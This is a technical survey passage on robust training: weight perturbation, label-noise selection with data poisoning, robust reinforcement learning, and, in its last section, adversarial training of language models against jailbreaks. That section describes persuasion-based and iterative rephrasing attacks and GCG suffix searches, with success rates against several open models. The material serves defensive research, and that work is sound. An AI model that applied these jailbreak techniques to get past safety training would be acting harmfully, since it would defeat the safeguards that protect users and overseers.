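They then split the attacked images by loss. Computing the weight perturbation from low-loss images alone was enough to stop the overfitting. When they used high-loss images instead, the overfitting continued and the network became less robust. Their method, robust weight perturbation (RWP), therefore computes the perturbation only from images with a loss of at most 1.7 on CIFAR-10, where the network gives the correct class a probability of at least 18%. The table gives percentage accuracy under 20-step ℓ∞ PGD for an 18-layer network, at its best epoch and at the end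 of training.

| Training | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 52.3 | 45.1 |
| With AWP | 55.5 | 54.6 |
| With RWP | 58.6 | 58.0 |

Most of AWP's advantage at the last epoch comes from avoiding a decline that early stopping would also avoid. When each method is evaluated at its best epoch, AWP's gain is about 3 points rather than 10.

On a wider network, RWP was 4.3 points better than AWP under PGD but only 0.8 points better under an attack that maximises a different loss. Part of RWP's gain over AWP may therefore be specific to PGD.

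The capacity explanation is plausible. If it is correct, wider networks should tolerate larger weight budgets, but Yu and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with networks of different sizes. Wu and colleagues suggested instead that large weight perturbations make a network hard to train, which would produce the same pattern.

### Bounds on joint input and weight errors

Training against input attacks can also make weight errors more damaging. *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) tested four-layer MNIST networks by attacking their inputs and weights at the same time. The network trained against input attacks was less robust to weight changes than one trained normally.

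They also derived a bound on how far a joint attack can move the difference between two classes' scores. A single unit that computes w · x shows where its terms come from. If an attacker changes each of the d inputs by at most ε_x and each weight by at most ε_w, the output changes by

(w + v) · (x + δ) − w · x = w · δ + v · x + v · δ

The size of this change is at most

ε_x‖w‖₁ + ε_w‖x‖₁ + d · ε_x · ε_w

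The last term appears only when both the inputs and the weights are perturbed. For d = 784, ε_x = 0.1, ε_w = 0.01, ‖w‖₁ = 40 and ‖x‖₁ = 100, the three terms are 4, 1 and 0.78. The joint bound is therefore about 16% larger than the sum of the separate bounds.

For a deeper network with errors in the weights of layer N, any layer except the last, the bound on the change in the score difference between classes i and j is

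‖w_i − w_j‖₁ · A · [ ε_N‖z‖₁ + ε_x · B · (‖W_N‖_∞ + d_N · ε_N) ]

Here w_i and w_j are the final-layer weights for the two classes, z is the input to layer N, W_N is that layer's weight matrix and d_N is its number of inputs. The norm ‖W‖_∞ is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. B is the product of these norms over the layers before N, and A is the product over the layers between N and the last. A second theorem covers errors in all layers at once.

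Multiplying the layer norms together makes the bound loose in deep networks. Three layers, each with a norm of 5, multiply the bound by 125, even if no actual error grows that much.

Tsai and colleagues added the bound to the training loss as a penalty. They scored each network by the area under the curve of its accuracy over a range of input and weight budgets. Adding the weight part of the penalty to adversarial training raised this score by about 24%. Using both parts of the penalty without adversarial examples did less well, so the bound was more useful as an addition to adversarial training than as a replacement. They tested only one small architecture on MNIST.

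### Why adversarial training interferes with selecting clean labels

A common way to handle wrong labels is to train on the examples with the smallest losses. As *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024) explains, networks take longer to memorise wrong labels than to learn correct ones, so a small loss early in training suggests that the label is correct.

Adversarial training makes high loss a less reliable sign of a wrong label, because a correctly labelled image can also have a high loss under attack. Around epoch 100, Wu and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified only about 60% of attacked CIFAR-10 training images correctly, although nobody had corrupted the labels. A rule that kept only the correctly classified images would discard about 40% of the data, including many images close to a class boundary.

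Wrong labels also do more harm in adversarial training than in ordinary training, because the network is trained to predict the wrong label throughout the perturbation set around a point instead of only at the point itself.

Selection also has weaknesses. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that selection errors accumulate, because the network trains on the examples it selects and then uses what it learned to select again. Networks also fit easy classes first, so *ProMix* (2022) selects examples within each class instead of comparing losses across classes. According to *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026), selecting within each batch wrongly assumes that all batches contain the same share of wrong labels. Selecting from the whole dataset is more accurate but needs an extra pass through the network, which takes little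 computation compared with the attacks in adversarial training.

### Training on corrupted images and labels together

*Effective and Robust Adversarial Training against Data and Label Corruptions* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) combines adversarial training with label selection in a method called ERAT. ERAT is meant for training on poisoned images and testing on clean ones. Some poisons add the same faint noise to every image of a class, so the network learns the noise instead of the objects. Adversarial training helps because a network that gives the same answer under any small perturbation cannot rely on that noise.

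After a warm-up, each epoch of ERAT goes through these steps:

1. Score every training example by the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the given label. Count the examples whose score is at most the average, which sets how many labels to keep.
2. Divide that number among the classes almost equally, giving slightly more to classes on which the network is more confident. In each class, keep the labels with the lowest scores.
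3. Remove the other labels, and use the network's own predictions on lightly altered copies of those images as targets.
4. For each batch, draw an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attack at random and run seven steps.
5. Train the network to give the kept label or the substitute target on both attacked and unattacked images.

The score in step 1 uses the images before ERAT attacks them. This avoids much of the interference, because an image that is merely easy to attack can still have a low score.

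The score is also higher when the model is confident in one wrong class. For the earlier image labelled "cat", with probabilities of 0.2 for cat, 0.7 for dog and 0.1 for truck, the score is 0.64 + 0.49 + 0.01 = 1.14. With probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, it falls to 0.96, although cross-entropy is 1.61 in both cases. The first prediction is stronger evidence that the label should have been "dog".

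The table gives percentage accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images when 60% of the training labels are wrong. These errors depend on the image, as human labeling mistakes often do. Each column shows results for a different poison, and random guessing would score 10%. UNICON selects labels but does not use adversarial training. MSPL handles both corruptions but needs their types specified in advance.

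| Training | Generated ℓ∞ noise | Class-wise ℓ∞ noise | Class-wise ℓ2 noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 19.9 | 10.0 | 20.2 |
| UNICON | 44.0 | 22.3 | 18.9 |
| MSPL | 72.1 | 61.8 | 90.7 |
| ERAT | 83.7 | 69.9 | 88.9 |
| ERAT without adversarial training | 32.0 | 11.1 | 10.5 |
| ERAT without label selection | 17.7 | 14.6 | 12.1 |
| ERAT without class balancing | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.2 |
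| ERAT with ℓ∞ attacks only | 84.4 | 70.4 | 28.2 |

Neither adversarial training nor label selection works well alone. Training on ℓ∞ attacks alone also leaves the network exposed to the ℓ2 poison.

Class balancing matters so much here because the label errors put 27,634 of the 50,000 images into one class. Without balancing, most of the selected images came from that class. When the wrong labels were spread evenly over the classes, ERAT still reached 84.4%, 74.3% and 82.0% without balancing.

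Zhang and colleagues did not attack the test images, so the results do not show whether ERAT also protects a model in use. They also assumed that the two corruptions are independent. An attacker who controls both could poison the images so that wrong labels look correct to the network, which would defeat the selection step.

### Which combinations are redundant

Adding a method does not always give a developer anything new. Hanselle and colleagues call a combination redundant if retuning one of its methods alone would give the same model. They worked this out exactly for linear models with squared loss and an intercept, for three methods:

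- **Gaussian noise** on the inputs, with variance σ², adds a penalty of σ²‖β‖², where β contains the feature weights.
- **Label smoothing** with strength α multiplies the whole solution by 1 − α.
- **Mixup** trains on weighted averages of pairs of examples and their labels, and it leaves the solution unchanged.

The Mixup result follows from the residuals, r_i = y_i − w · x_i. If Mixup gives two examples weights of λ and 1 − λ, the squared residual of the mixture is

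(λr_i + (1 − λ)r_j)² = λr_i² + (1 − λ)r_j² − λ(1 − λ)(r_i − r_j)²

Let R be the mean squared residual, r̄ the mean residual and c the average of λ(1 − λ). The average of (r_i − r_j)² over random pairs is 2(R − r̄²), so the Mixup loss is

R_mix = R − 2c(R − r̄²) = (1 − 2c)R + 2c·r̄²

A model with an intercept has r̄ = 0 at the minimum of R. Both terms are therefore smallest at the ordinary solution, so Mixup does not change that solution.

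Adding Gaussian noise to Mixup gives the objective (1 − 2c)R + σ²‖β‖². Dividing by 1 − 2c doesn't change the solution, so the combination is equivalent to noise alone with variance σ²/(1 − 2c). If λ is uniform between 0 and 1, c is 1/6, so Mixup plus noise with variance 0.10 is equivalent to noise alone with variance 0.15. Combining Mixup with label smoothing is also redundant.

Combining label smoothing with input noise has an effect that neither can produce alone. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances 1 and 4. Input noise with variance 1 multiplies their weights by 1/2 and 4/5, and adding label smoothing with α = 0.2 reduces these factors to 0.40 and 0.64. Noise alone would need a variance of 1.5 to produce the first factor and 2.25 to produce the second, so no single noise level can produce both. Label smoothing alone can't either, because it always shrinks both weights by the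 same factor.

These results do not carry over to other models. For example, the model b + wx² fits the points (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) exactly. Mixup can average the first and third points into (0, 1), which contradicts the second and changes the solution. Neural networks are also non-linear, so developers have to test combinations on them.

### One procedure for many combinations

The four-stage procedure introduced earlier makes such tests possible. In their experiments, Hanselle and colleagues used Mixup and Gaussian noise in stage 1, three ℓ2 PGD steps in stage 2, smoothed or relaxed labels in stage 3, and extra weight on high or low losses in stage 4.

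The attack in stage 2 maximises ordinary cross-entropy, whatever the label method does later. On CIFAR-10, an epoch takes about 25 seconds with the attack and 7 without it.

Stage 4 raises the same difficulty as selecting clean labels, since a high-loss example may be rare and deserve more weight, or mislabelled and deserve less. Hanselle and colleagues let the search choose whether to give high losses more or less weight. On CIFAR-10, to which they added no label errors for the main tests, 12 of the 15 selected combinations that used this stage gave high losses more weight.

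The stage is most useful when the training data identify the groups that matter. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background can mislead the model, reweighting the four groups worked best at an intermediate strength, raising accuracy on the worst group from 76.6% to 82.4%. Putting nearly all the weight on the worst group gave 79.7%, partly because the smallest group has only 56 images and is missing from about a fifth of the batches.

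### Testing the combinations under distribution shift

For their main experiments, Hanselle and colleagues trained 18-layer networks with all 32 combinations of five methods: noise, Mixup, input attacks, label smoothing and reweighting. They tried the same number of settings for each combination. They trained the networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, which has 19 types of corruption in four groups.

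The second task used HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences between pairs of chatbot responses. A small network learned from helpfulness comparisons and then predicted harmlessness comparisons, for which random guessing has an error of 0.5.

The table shows the test error of the best single method and the best combination, according to the data used to select them.

| Task | Data used for selection | Single method | Combination |
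|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Unaltered images | 0.244 | 0.240 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Other corruption groups | 0.167 | 0.148 |
| CIFAR-10-C | The target corruption group | 0.140 | 0.122 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness comparisons | 0.480 | 0.474 |
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness comparisons | 0.386 | 0.321 |

Ordinary training had errors of 0.251 and 0.490. Combinations beat single methods in every row, but the choice of selection data made a larger difference on CIFAR-10-C, and the search gave almost no improvement with unaltered images.

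The error of 0.321 on HH-RLHF required labelled examples from the target task, so a developer who cannot foresee the shift should not expect the same result. The network also used embeddings from a model already trained on HH-RLHF, which makes the shift milder than it would be for an entirely new kind of data.

On CIFAR-10-C, combining more than three methods did not reduce the error further. The lowest errors for combinations of one to five methods were 0.208, 0.173, 0.157, 0.158 and 0.163. The best combination of three was Mixup, input attacks and label smoothing.

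Training length can exaggerate such gains. With a quarter of the labels wrong, Mixup's advantage over ordinary training was 1.8 points after 60 epochs and 7.2 after 180, because ordinary training had continued past its best point. When the length of each run was chosen using validation data, the advantage was 1.9 points.

### When the dominant source is unknown

Averaging the three sets of CIFAR-10-C runs for each corruption group shows where the selection data mattered. The table gives the error of the selected combination.

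| Target group | Selected on unaltered images | Selected on other groups | Selected on the target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.447 | 0.215 | 0.140 |
| Blur | 0.232 | 0.141 | 0.138 |
| Weather | 0.142 | 0.119 | 0.108 |
| Digital | 0.140 | 0.119 | 0.100 |

A developer who does not know which shift will occur should validate on several plausible ones. Validating on even the wrong corruptions halved the error on noise and did nearly as well as the best possible choice on blur. The remaining gap on noise shows that the range of validation shifts still matters.

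Without shifted data, it is safer to fix the methods in advance and use ordinary validation data only to set their strengths. On CIFAR-10-C, input attacks alone, tuned this way, gave an error of 0.195, compared with 0.240 when the methods were also chosen using unaltered images. The corresponding errors on HH-RLHF were 0.401 and 0.474. Using all five methods on CIFAR-10-C gave an error of 0.163, only slightly worse than the best three.

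Ordinary validation data are a poor basis for choosing methods because they show the drawbacks of robustness but few of its benefits. On HH-RLHF, no method at any strength improved the validation loss, even though several greatly reduced the error after the distribution shift.

However, input attacks are not a safe default for every shift. Across the combinations, including them raised the error by 6.2 points on images with altered contrast and by 2.6 points on images with fog. The experiments left out weight errors. A developer who expects these can round or perturb each candidate model's weights during validation, which needs no further training.

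## Controllers with uncertain observations, actions and dynamics

A controller's mistakes change the situations it faces later, whereas a classifier's mistake on one image does not affect the next. Developers often train controllers by reinforcement learning, in which an agent, such as the software that steers a robot, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action using a rule called its policy. It then receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state that depends on the old state and the action. The agent learns to maximise its return, the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. A value function estimates the future return from any state.

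Uncertainty can enter this loop at four points:

- Observation: a sensor reports the wrong state. The true state stays the same, but the policy acts on false information.
- Action: a motor does something different from what the policy chose.
- Dynamics: the environment responds differently than in training, for example because the robot carries a heavier load.
- Reward: the agent receives the wrong reward. This matters only during training, as Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL Using Curriculum Learning*, point out, because a finished policy no longer uses rewards.

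### Training against one kind of disturbance

Most robust methods deal with one of these sources. They treat training as a game in which the agent maximises the return while an adversary picks disturbances that minimise it.

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, studied two games in which an adversary interferes with the agent's actions. In the takeover game, the adversary has probability α of replacing the agent's action with its own. In the mixing game, the environment receives (1 − α)a + αā, where a is the agent's action and ā is the adversary's. Suppose α is 0.1, the agent chooses 0.8 and the adversary chooses −1. The takeover game applies 0.8 nine times out of ten and −1 otherwise, like an occasional shove. The mixing game always applies 0.62, like a constant opposing force.

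The takeover game always has a deterministic optimal policy, but the mixing game may require a random one. For example, suppose actions range from −1 to 1 and the reward is the absolute value of the applied action. In the mixing game, an agent that always plays 1 earns 0.8, because the adversary plays −1. An agent that picks 1 or −1 at random earns 0.9 on average, because the adversary must act without seeing which one the agent picked.

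Tessler and colleagues trained neural network policies for both games on simulated robots, then tested them with body masses that had not occurred in training. In most environments, both kinds of policy did better than ordinarily trained policies, even without disturbances. Policies trained with the takeover game did worse than ordinarily trained ones at balancing an inverted pendulum. The adversary may have been too strong for that task, or the settings, which came from a hopping robot, may not have suited it.

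Training a controller against an adversary that can take over its actions also protects it against some errors in the dynamics. Tessler and colleagues proved that this training is equivalent to preparing for the worst case in a particular set of altered dynamics and rewards, but the set contains only changes that some action could cause.

A more direct approach is to define a set of possible dynamics, called an uncertainty set, and find the policy that performs best under the worst member. This is NP-hard for arbitrary sets, so no efficient general method is known. Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization*, allowed physical parameters such as friction to vary around their training values. They replaced the search for the worst parameters with a penalty that grows with the sensitivity of future value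 to those parameters. Their method can also let parameters vary more when future value is more sensitive to them. In a small task of moving a particle to a target, the sensitivity at one point was 0.8 to horizontal friction and 0.6 to vertical friction, so the method allowed horizontal friction to vary by a third more.

### Why errors compound

The combined perturbation sets described earlier apply to a single input, but each disturbance to a controller also affects its next state. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Sequential Decisions from Multiple Sources via Group-Robust Markov Decision Processes* that a policy therefore changes the states in which it earns later rewards.

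A simple controller shows what can happen. Its task is to keep a position x at zero:

x_{t+1} = g · x_t + u_t

u_t = −0.7 · (x_t + o) + d

Here u_t is the applied action, o is an observation error and d is an action error. The parameter g sets the dynamics and was 1.2 in training. Without errors, the controller halves x at every step. The table shows where x settles under constant errors.

| Disturbance | Share of x left after each step | Final position |
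|---|---|---|
| Observation error of −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Action error of 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| g = 1.6 instead of 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| All three | 0.9 | 1.70 |

Separately, the errors move x by a total of 0.34, but together they move it five times as far. The harm is super-additive, meaning that the sources do more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. The change in dynamics is harmless by itself because x still shrinks to zero, only more slowly. When the other errors keep pushing x away, this slower correction lets their effects accumulate. If g rises to 1.7, the controller no longer corrects anything, and x grows by 0.17 at every step without limit.

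Assuming that every source is at its worst at once can also be too pessimistic. Xu and colleagues wanted one treatment policy for several hospitals, where patients may differ in their immediate outcomes (the reward) and later condition (the dynamics). Suppose a treatment has a reward of 0.5 and a future value of 2 in one hospital, and a reward of 0.9 and a future value of 1 in another. Taking the worst reward and the worst future value separately gives 1.5, which is lower than the total at either hospital. Xu and colleagues link the reward and dynamics for each feature of the patient and treatment, so with a single feature the worst case is 1.9, the total for the second hospital. With several features, the worst case can still combine parts of different hospitals.

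### Raising two kinds of noise in turn

Agrawal and colleagues trained teams of agents under two kinds of noise at once. Multi-agent learning is already unstable, because each agent's environment changes as the others learn. They therefore used curriculum learning, which starts with easy tasks and gradually makes them harder. For observation and action noise, training goes as follows:

1. Train without noise until the agents succeed.
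2. Raise the action noise by one step and train until they succeed again.
3. Skip any higher levels of action noise that the agents can already handle.
4. Raise the observation noise in the same way, keeping the action noise.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until neither level can rise further.

For combinations that include reward noise, the method follows the same order, with reward noise first. It never skips levels of reward noise, because testing a finished policy does not show how much reward noise the policy could have learned under.

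In the main task, three agents must occupy three landmarks without colliding. With only one kind of noise present, the curriculum raised the largest amount under which the agents could learn. This limit rose from a standard deviation of 9 to 47 for reward noise, from 0.5 to 1.1 for observation noise, and from 2.0 to 2.4 for action noise.

Adding a second kind of noise had mixed effects. Agents that also trained with reward noise tolerated observation noise of only about 0.8 before their success rate fell below 90%. Reward noise did not reduce their tolerance of action noise, since they still succeeded 96% of the time at 2.4. The table shows success rates (%) for agents trained on observation and action noise together.

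| Observation noise | No action noise | Action noise 1 | Action noise 2 | Action noise 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 98 | 92 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 98 | 95 | 80 | 40 |
| 1 | 93 | 80 | 60 | 26 |

The harm in the bottom right corner is clearly super-additive. The largest observation noise alone causes 7% of attempts to fail and the largest action noise alone 4%, but together they cause 74% to fail. If the two caused failures independently, only 11% would fail. The interaction almost disappears at lower noise levels, so the agents may tolerate disturbance from any source until the total exceeds some limit. Testing each source separately, even at full strength, would miss the interaction.

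These results do not show how much the order of training matters, because Agrawal and colleagues did not compare the curriculum with training on both kinds of noise at full strength from the start. They also used random noise, although their formal objective is defined by the worst disturbance in each uncertainty set. They left out combinations of three kinds of noise because these made learning difficult and lowered the final robustness.

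### Weighting mild and severe disturbances in Fuz-RL

Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fuz-RL*, set out to handle observation, action and dynamics uncertainty together. Their method extends safe reinforcement learning, in which the agent also incurs costs for unsafe behaviour and must keep the expected total within a limit B. The robust version of this goal is

max_π min_{p∈P} E[ Σ γ^t r_t ]  subject to  max_{p∈P} E[ Σ γ^t c_t ] ≤ B

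where π is the policy, r_t and c_t are the reward and cost at step t, and P contains all dynamics p within some distance of those in training. Solving this directly means searching for the worst dynamics throughout training. Fuz-RL instead divides P into K levels, from mild to severe, and combines the agent's estimated values at those levels.

The weights come from a fuzzy measure m, which gives every group of levels a weight between 0 and 1. The full set has weight 1, and adding a level to a group never lowers its weight. Unlike probabilities, the weights of separate groups do not have to add up. In a λ-fuzzy measure, two groups A and B with no level in common combine as

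m(A ∪ B) = m(A) + m(B) + λ · m(A) · m(B)

A positive λ makes the measure super-additive. Only the weights g_k of the single levels, called densities, need to be chosen, because λ then follows from the requirement that the full set has weight 1:

(1 + λg_1) · (1 + λg_2) · … · (1 + λg_K) = 1 + λ

For two levels with densities 0.3 and 0.4, this becomes 1 + 0.7λ + 0.12λ² = 1 + λ, so λ is 2.5. The joint weight is 0.3 + 0.4 + 2.5 × 0.12 = 1.0, while the densities alone add up to 0.7. In general, λ is positive if the densities add up to less than 1, zero if they add up to exactly 1, and negative if they exceed 1.

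Wan and colleagues motivate this measure by pointing to sources of uncertainty that do more harm together than separately. But they define it over levels of severity, so λ can represent an interaction between mild and severe disturbances but not one between different sources, such as sensor noise and motor noise.

### The Choquet integral as a worst case

The Choquet integral uses the measure to compute a weighted average. It sorts the levels from the highest value to the lowest and weights each one by how much it adds to the measure of the levels before it. Suppose the agent expects a return of 10 under the mild level and 4 under the severe one, with densities of 0.3 and 0.4. The mild level gets weight 0.3 and the severe level gets the remaining 0.7, so the integral is 5.8.

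For a positive λ, this is also a worst case over a set of probability distributions called the core. The core contains every distribution that gives each group of levels at least its weight under m. In the example, the mild level must have a probability of at least 0.3 and the severe level at least 0.4. The average is lowest when the severe level has its highest possible probability, 0.7, which again gives 5.8. For costs, Fuz-RL is meant to take the highest average in the core.

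Fuz-RL uses this integral in place of the ordinary average over next states when it updates the value function. Wan and colleagues prove that each exact update shrinks the distance between any two value functions to at most γ times what it was, so repeated updates converge to a single value function. Their proof wrongly treats the integral as linear, but the result still holds because adding a constant to every value raises the integral by the same constant.

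Their main theorem states that solving the Fuz-RL problem is equivalent to solving the robust problem over P. It has three conditions:

- Every distribution in the core corresponds to dynamics in P.
- The core contains the dynamics with the lowest return.
- The core contains the dynamics with the highest cost.

Most of the conclusion follows directly from these conditions, because a core that lies inside P and contains P's worst member must have the same worst case as P. The worst dynamics also depend on the policy, so the conditions must still hold as the policy changes.

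According to the proof, they hold because the network gives every level a positive density, but positive densities prevent them from holding. In the example, the severe level has the worst dynamics, with a return of 4. The core excludes a distribution that puts all its probability on that level, because the mild level must have at least 0.3. The integral is therefore 5.8, not 4. The same happens whenever all densities are positive and the levels have different values.

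In practice, Fuz-RL is less pessimistic than the robust problem, which may be an advantage. Wan and colleagues report that, on a simple simulated system, it achieved 2.17 times the return of a min-max method and behaved safely in 97% of cases. Exact solutions to equivalent problems would have the same worst-case return, but the Fuz-RL agent could enter regions that the min-max method excluded as unsafe in the worst case.

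### Does the interaction survive in training?

A small neural network produces the densities from the current state. Wan and colleagues write that it ends in a softmax, whose outputs always add up to 1. A sum of 1 forces λ to zero, which removes the interaction and reduces the Choquet integral to an ordinary weighted average. They also keep each density between 0.0001 and 0.9999, but this can only raise the sum slightly above 1, so it cannot make λ positive.

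Their proof of the equivalence theorem refers instead to a sigmoid, which limits each output to between 0 and 1 separately, so the sum can take other values. An untrained network might give ten outputs near 0.5, which sum to about 5 and make λ about −0.999. The measure would be super-additive only if the ten densities averaged less than 0.1.

The published formula for rewards adds a complication because it builds its groups from the lowest value up. The table applies both this order and the reverse to the example with values of 10 and 4.

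| Densities (mild, severe) | λ | Standard integral | Published formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.4 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 0.6, 0.7 | −0.71 | 7.6 | 5.8 |

The published formula gives the most optimistic average in the core when λ is positive, and is pessimistic only when λ is negative. With a softmax, the order makes no difference. The cost formula also appears to contain an error, since its weights sum to the density of a single level instead of 1. The paper does not make clear which function or formulas produced its results.

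If the network used a softmax, Fuz-RL learns a weighted average over noise levels, much like the adaptive loss weights described earlier. Training also adjusts the network's densities to predict the returns and costs the agent received. This can make the value estimates more accurate, but it does not directly push the network to put more weight on the worst noise level.

### State noise as a stand-in for every source

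Fuz-RL estimates the value at level k by averaging the value function over five copies of the state, each with added Gaussian noise. The noise has a standard deviation of k times a base amount, so with a base of 0.1 and ten levels, the standard deviation ranges from 0.1 to 1.0. The method does not perturb actions or dynamics separately.

This is a reasonable approximation over one step, since a wrong action or an unexpected response also leads to a different next state. But it misses several features of the real disturbances:

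- A force on a cart changes its motion in particular directions, while Gaussian noise spreads over every part of the state.
- A pole that is too long stays too long for the whole episode, while the noise is independent at every step. In the controller example, it was the lasting change in dynamics that let the other errors build up.
- A false observation leaves the true state unchanged, but a value computed at a noisy state treats the environment as having really moved.

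In the experiments with all three disturbances, the simulator also applies them during training, so the agent can learn from their joint effects, although the fuzzy measure still cannot distinguish between the sources.

### Fuz-RL's results

Wan and colleagues added their method to three safe reinforcement learning algorithms and tested each modified algorithm on four tasks, two with a pole on a cart and two with a quadrotor. Their tables cover only one disturbance at a time. The averages below are over the 12 combinations of task and algorithm.

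| Disturbance in testing | Return without Fuz-RL | Return with Fuz-RL | Violations without (%) | Violations with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 107.4 | 116.1 | 31 | 24 |
| Action | 76.3 | 96.5 | 41 | 34 |
| Dynamics | 111.9 | 125.5 | 30 | 23 |

Returns rose in 31 of the 36 comparisons, and safety violations fell in 29. Many of the gains are smaller than the variation between runs, but their consistency suggests a real improvement. Return improved most under action disturbances, so state noise seems to be a useful stand-in for them.

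Fuz-RL's advantage over RAMU, an earlier robust method, was mostly in return. It had a higher return in 30 of 36 comparisons but fewer violations in only 16, with three ties.

Wan and colleagues published only curves, without numerical results, for all three disturbances together. They also describe tests on four navigation tasks as multi-source, but mention only observation noise in the set-up. The evidence for the combined case, which is the purpose of the method, is therefore weaker than the evidence for each source alone.

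A test on a simulated power grid used more persistent errors, again from one source at a time. Fuz-RL improved the return by 11.6% under noisy measurements and by 8.9% when control signals were delayed and biased. When the generators' physical parameters had drifted by up to 10%, it improved the return by only 1.5%, although violations fell from 52% to 47%. This fits the concern that independent state noise is a poor substitute for lasting changes in the dynamics.

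Wan and colleagues also varied the number of levels and got the best results with 5 to 15. Risk stayed high with a single level, and 25 levels lowered the reward. They did not compare the Choquet integral with a plain average over the same noisy states, so the gains could come from the noise alone.

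## Language models trained against attacks in embedding space and in text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Developers train it to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that makes it comply anyway. The model should refuse however a user words the request, so the uncertainty set contains every prompt with the same harmful intent. Projected gradient descent doesn't work directly on text because an attacker can replace one token with another but can't change a token slightly, the way an image attack can change a pixel.

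### Searching in text and in embedding space

Some text attacks rephrase the whole request, either with a fixed list of persuasion strategies or by having another language model revise the wording after each refusal. Others append a suffix whose tokens make a harmful answer more likely. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible suffixes of 20 tokens, so a search can cover only a tiny fraction of them. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) tested models with a standard suffix search called GCG, which compared 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 per request. Repeating such a search throughout training takes a lot of computation.

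Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, perturbed the embeddings instead of the text. Embeddings are lists of numbers, so projected gradient descent works on them, and ten steps per request can be enough. Most of the perturbed embeddings do not match any token, so no user could type them, but they serve as a stand-in for text attacks during training.

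*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) gave the first theoretical explanation of why training against attacks in embedding space helps. Fu and Wang studied a simplified, linear version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on regression problems given in its prompt. Their upper bound on the model's error under a suffix attack falls as training allows larger changes to the embeddings. The theorem does not cover rephrasing attacks, and a linear model is far simpler than a chatbot.

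### Why continuous training neglects rephrased requests

A perturbation in embedding space keeps the same number of tokens as the original request and moves each token's embedding only a short distance. A rephrased request can be several times longer and share few words with the original, so it lies outside the set of inputs that continuous training covers.

After continuous training of Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, suffix attacks succeeded on 12.5% of harmful requests, but iterative rephrasing succeeded on 55.0%. After training on rephrased text alone, suffix attacks succeeded on 55.0% and iterative rephrasing on 15.0%.

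### How MixAT combines the two sources

MixAT centres the continuous perturbation on a rephrased request. Let R(x) be the set of rephrasings of a request x, and let x + δ stand for the embeddings of x plus a perturbation δ. MixAT and its variant DualAT then use these sets:

S_MixAT = { x′ + δ : x′ ∈ R(x), ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε }

S_DualAT = R(x) ∪ { x + δ : ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε }

The MixAT set has the same form as the full-strength combination described earlier, since both changes apply to the same request. DualAT uses a union, so each training example has one change or the other. A mixing probability α decides what happens in each batch:

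| Method | With probability α | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| MixAT | Rephrased request with continuous perturbation | Original request with continuous perturbation |
| DualAT | Rephrased request, no further change | Original request with continuous perturbation |

DualAT picks one of two losses for each batch, so over many batches it minimises their weighted sum, with weights α and 1 − α. When α is 0, DualAT and MixAT are both ordinary continuous training. When α is 1, DualAT trains only on rephrased text, while MixAT still perturbs every rephrased request.

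The loss has three terms, each averaged over its data:

L = log P(ŷ | x̂) − log P(y_s | x̂) − log P(y_u | x_u)

Here x̂ is the attacked request, ŷ is a harmful answer, y_s is a fixed refusal, and x_u and y_u are an ordinary request and its answer. Minimising L makes the harmful answer less likely and the refusal more likely, while the last term preserves the model's behaviour on ordinary requests. The continuous attack searches for the δ that makes ŷ most likely.

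Dékány and colleagues based their rephrasings on 40 persuasion strategies and set α to 0.5. Attacks have to be updated as the model changes during training. When the team generated all the attacks in advance against the original model, the resulting models were much easier to break.

### Results with the at-least-one measure

Different attacks often succeed on different requests, so a low success rate for each one can hide a high combined rate. Dékány and colleagues therefore also reported the at-least-one attack success rate, the share of requests on which any of the attacks succeeds:

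(1/N) Σ_i max_j s_ij

where s_ij is 1 if attack j succeeds on request i and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of requests. This is the counterpart of union accuracy, which counts successes of the model instead of failures. The rate can only rise as testers add attacks, so rates from different sets of attacks are not comparable.

The main tests used 40 harmful requests and seven types of attack, including the plain request. The table gives attack success rates (%) on Zephyr-7B; lower is better.

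| Training | Plain request | Persuasion | Iterative rephrasing | Suffix | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| Continuous only | 0.0 | 25.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 | 67.5 |
| Rephrasing only | 17.5 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 77.5 |
| DualAT | 2.5 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 22.5 |
| MixAT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 |

Results on five other open models were similar, with one exception. The table gives at-least-one rates (%).

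| Model | No defence | Continuous only | Rephrasing only | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 90.0 | 82.5 | 70.0 | 25.0 |
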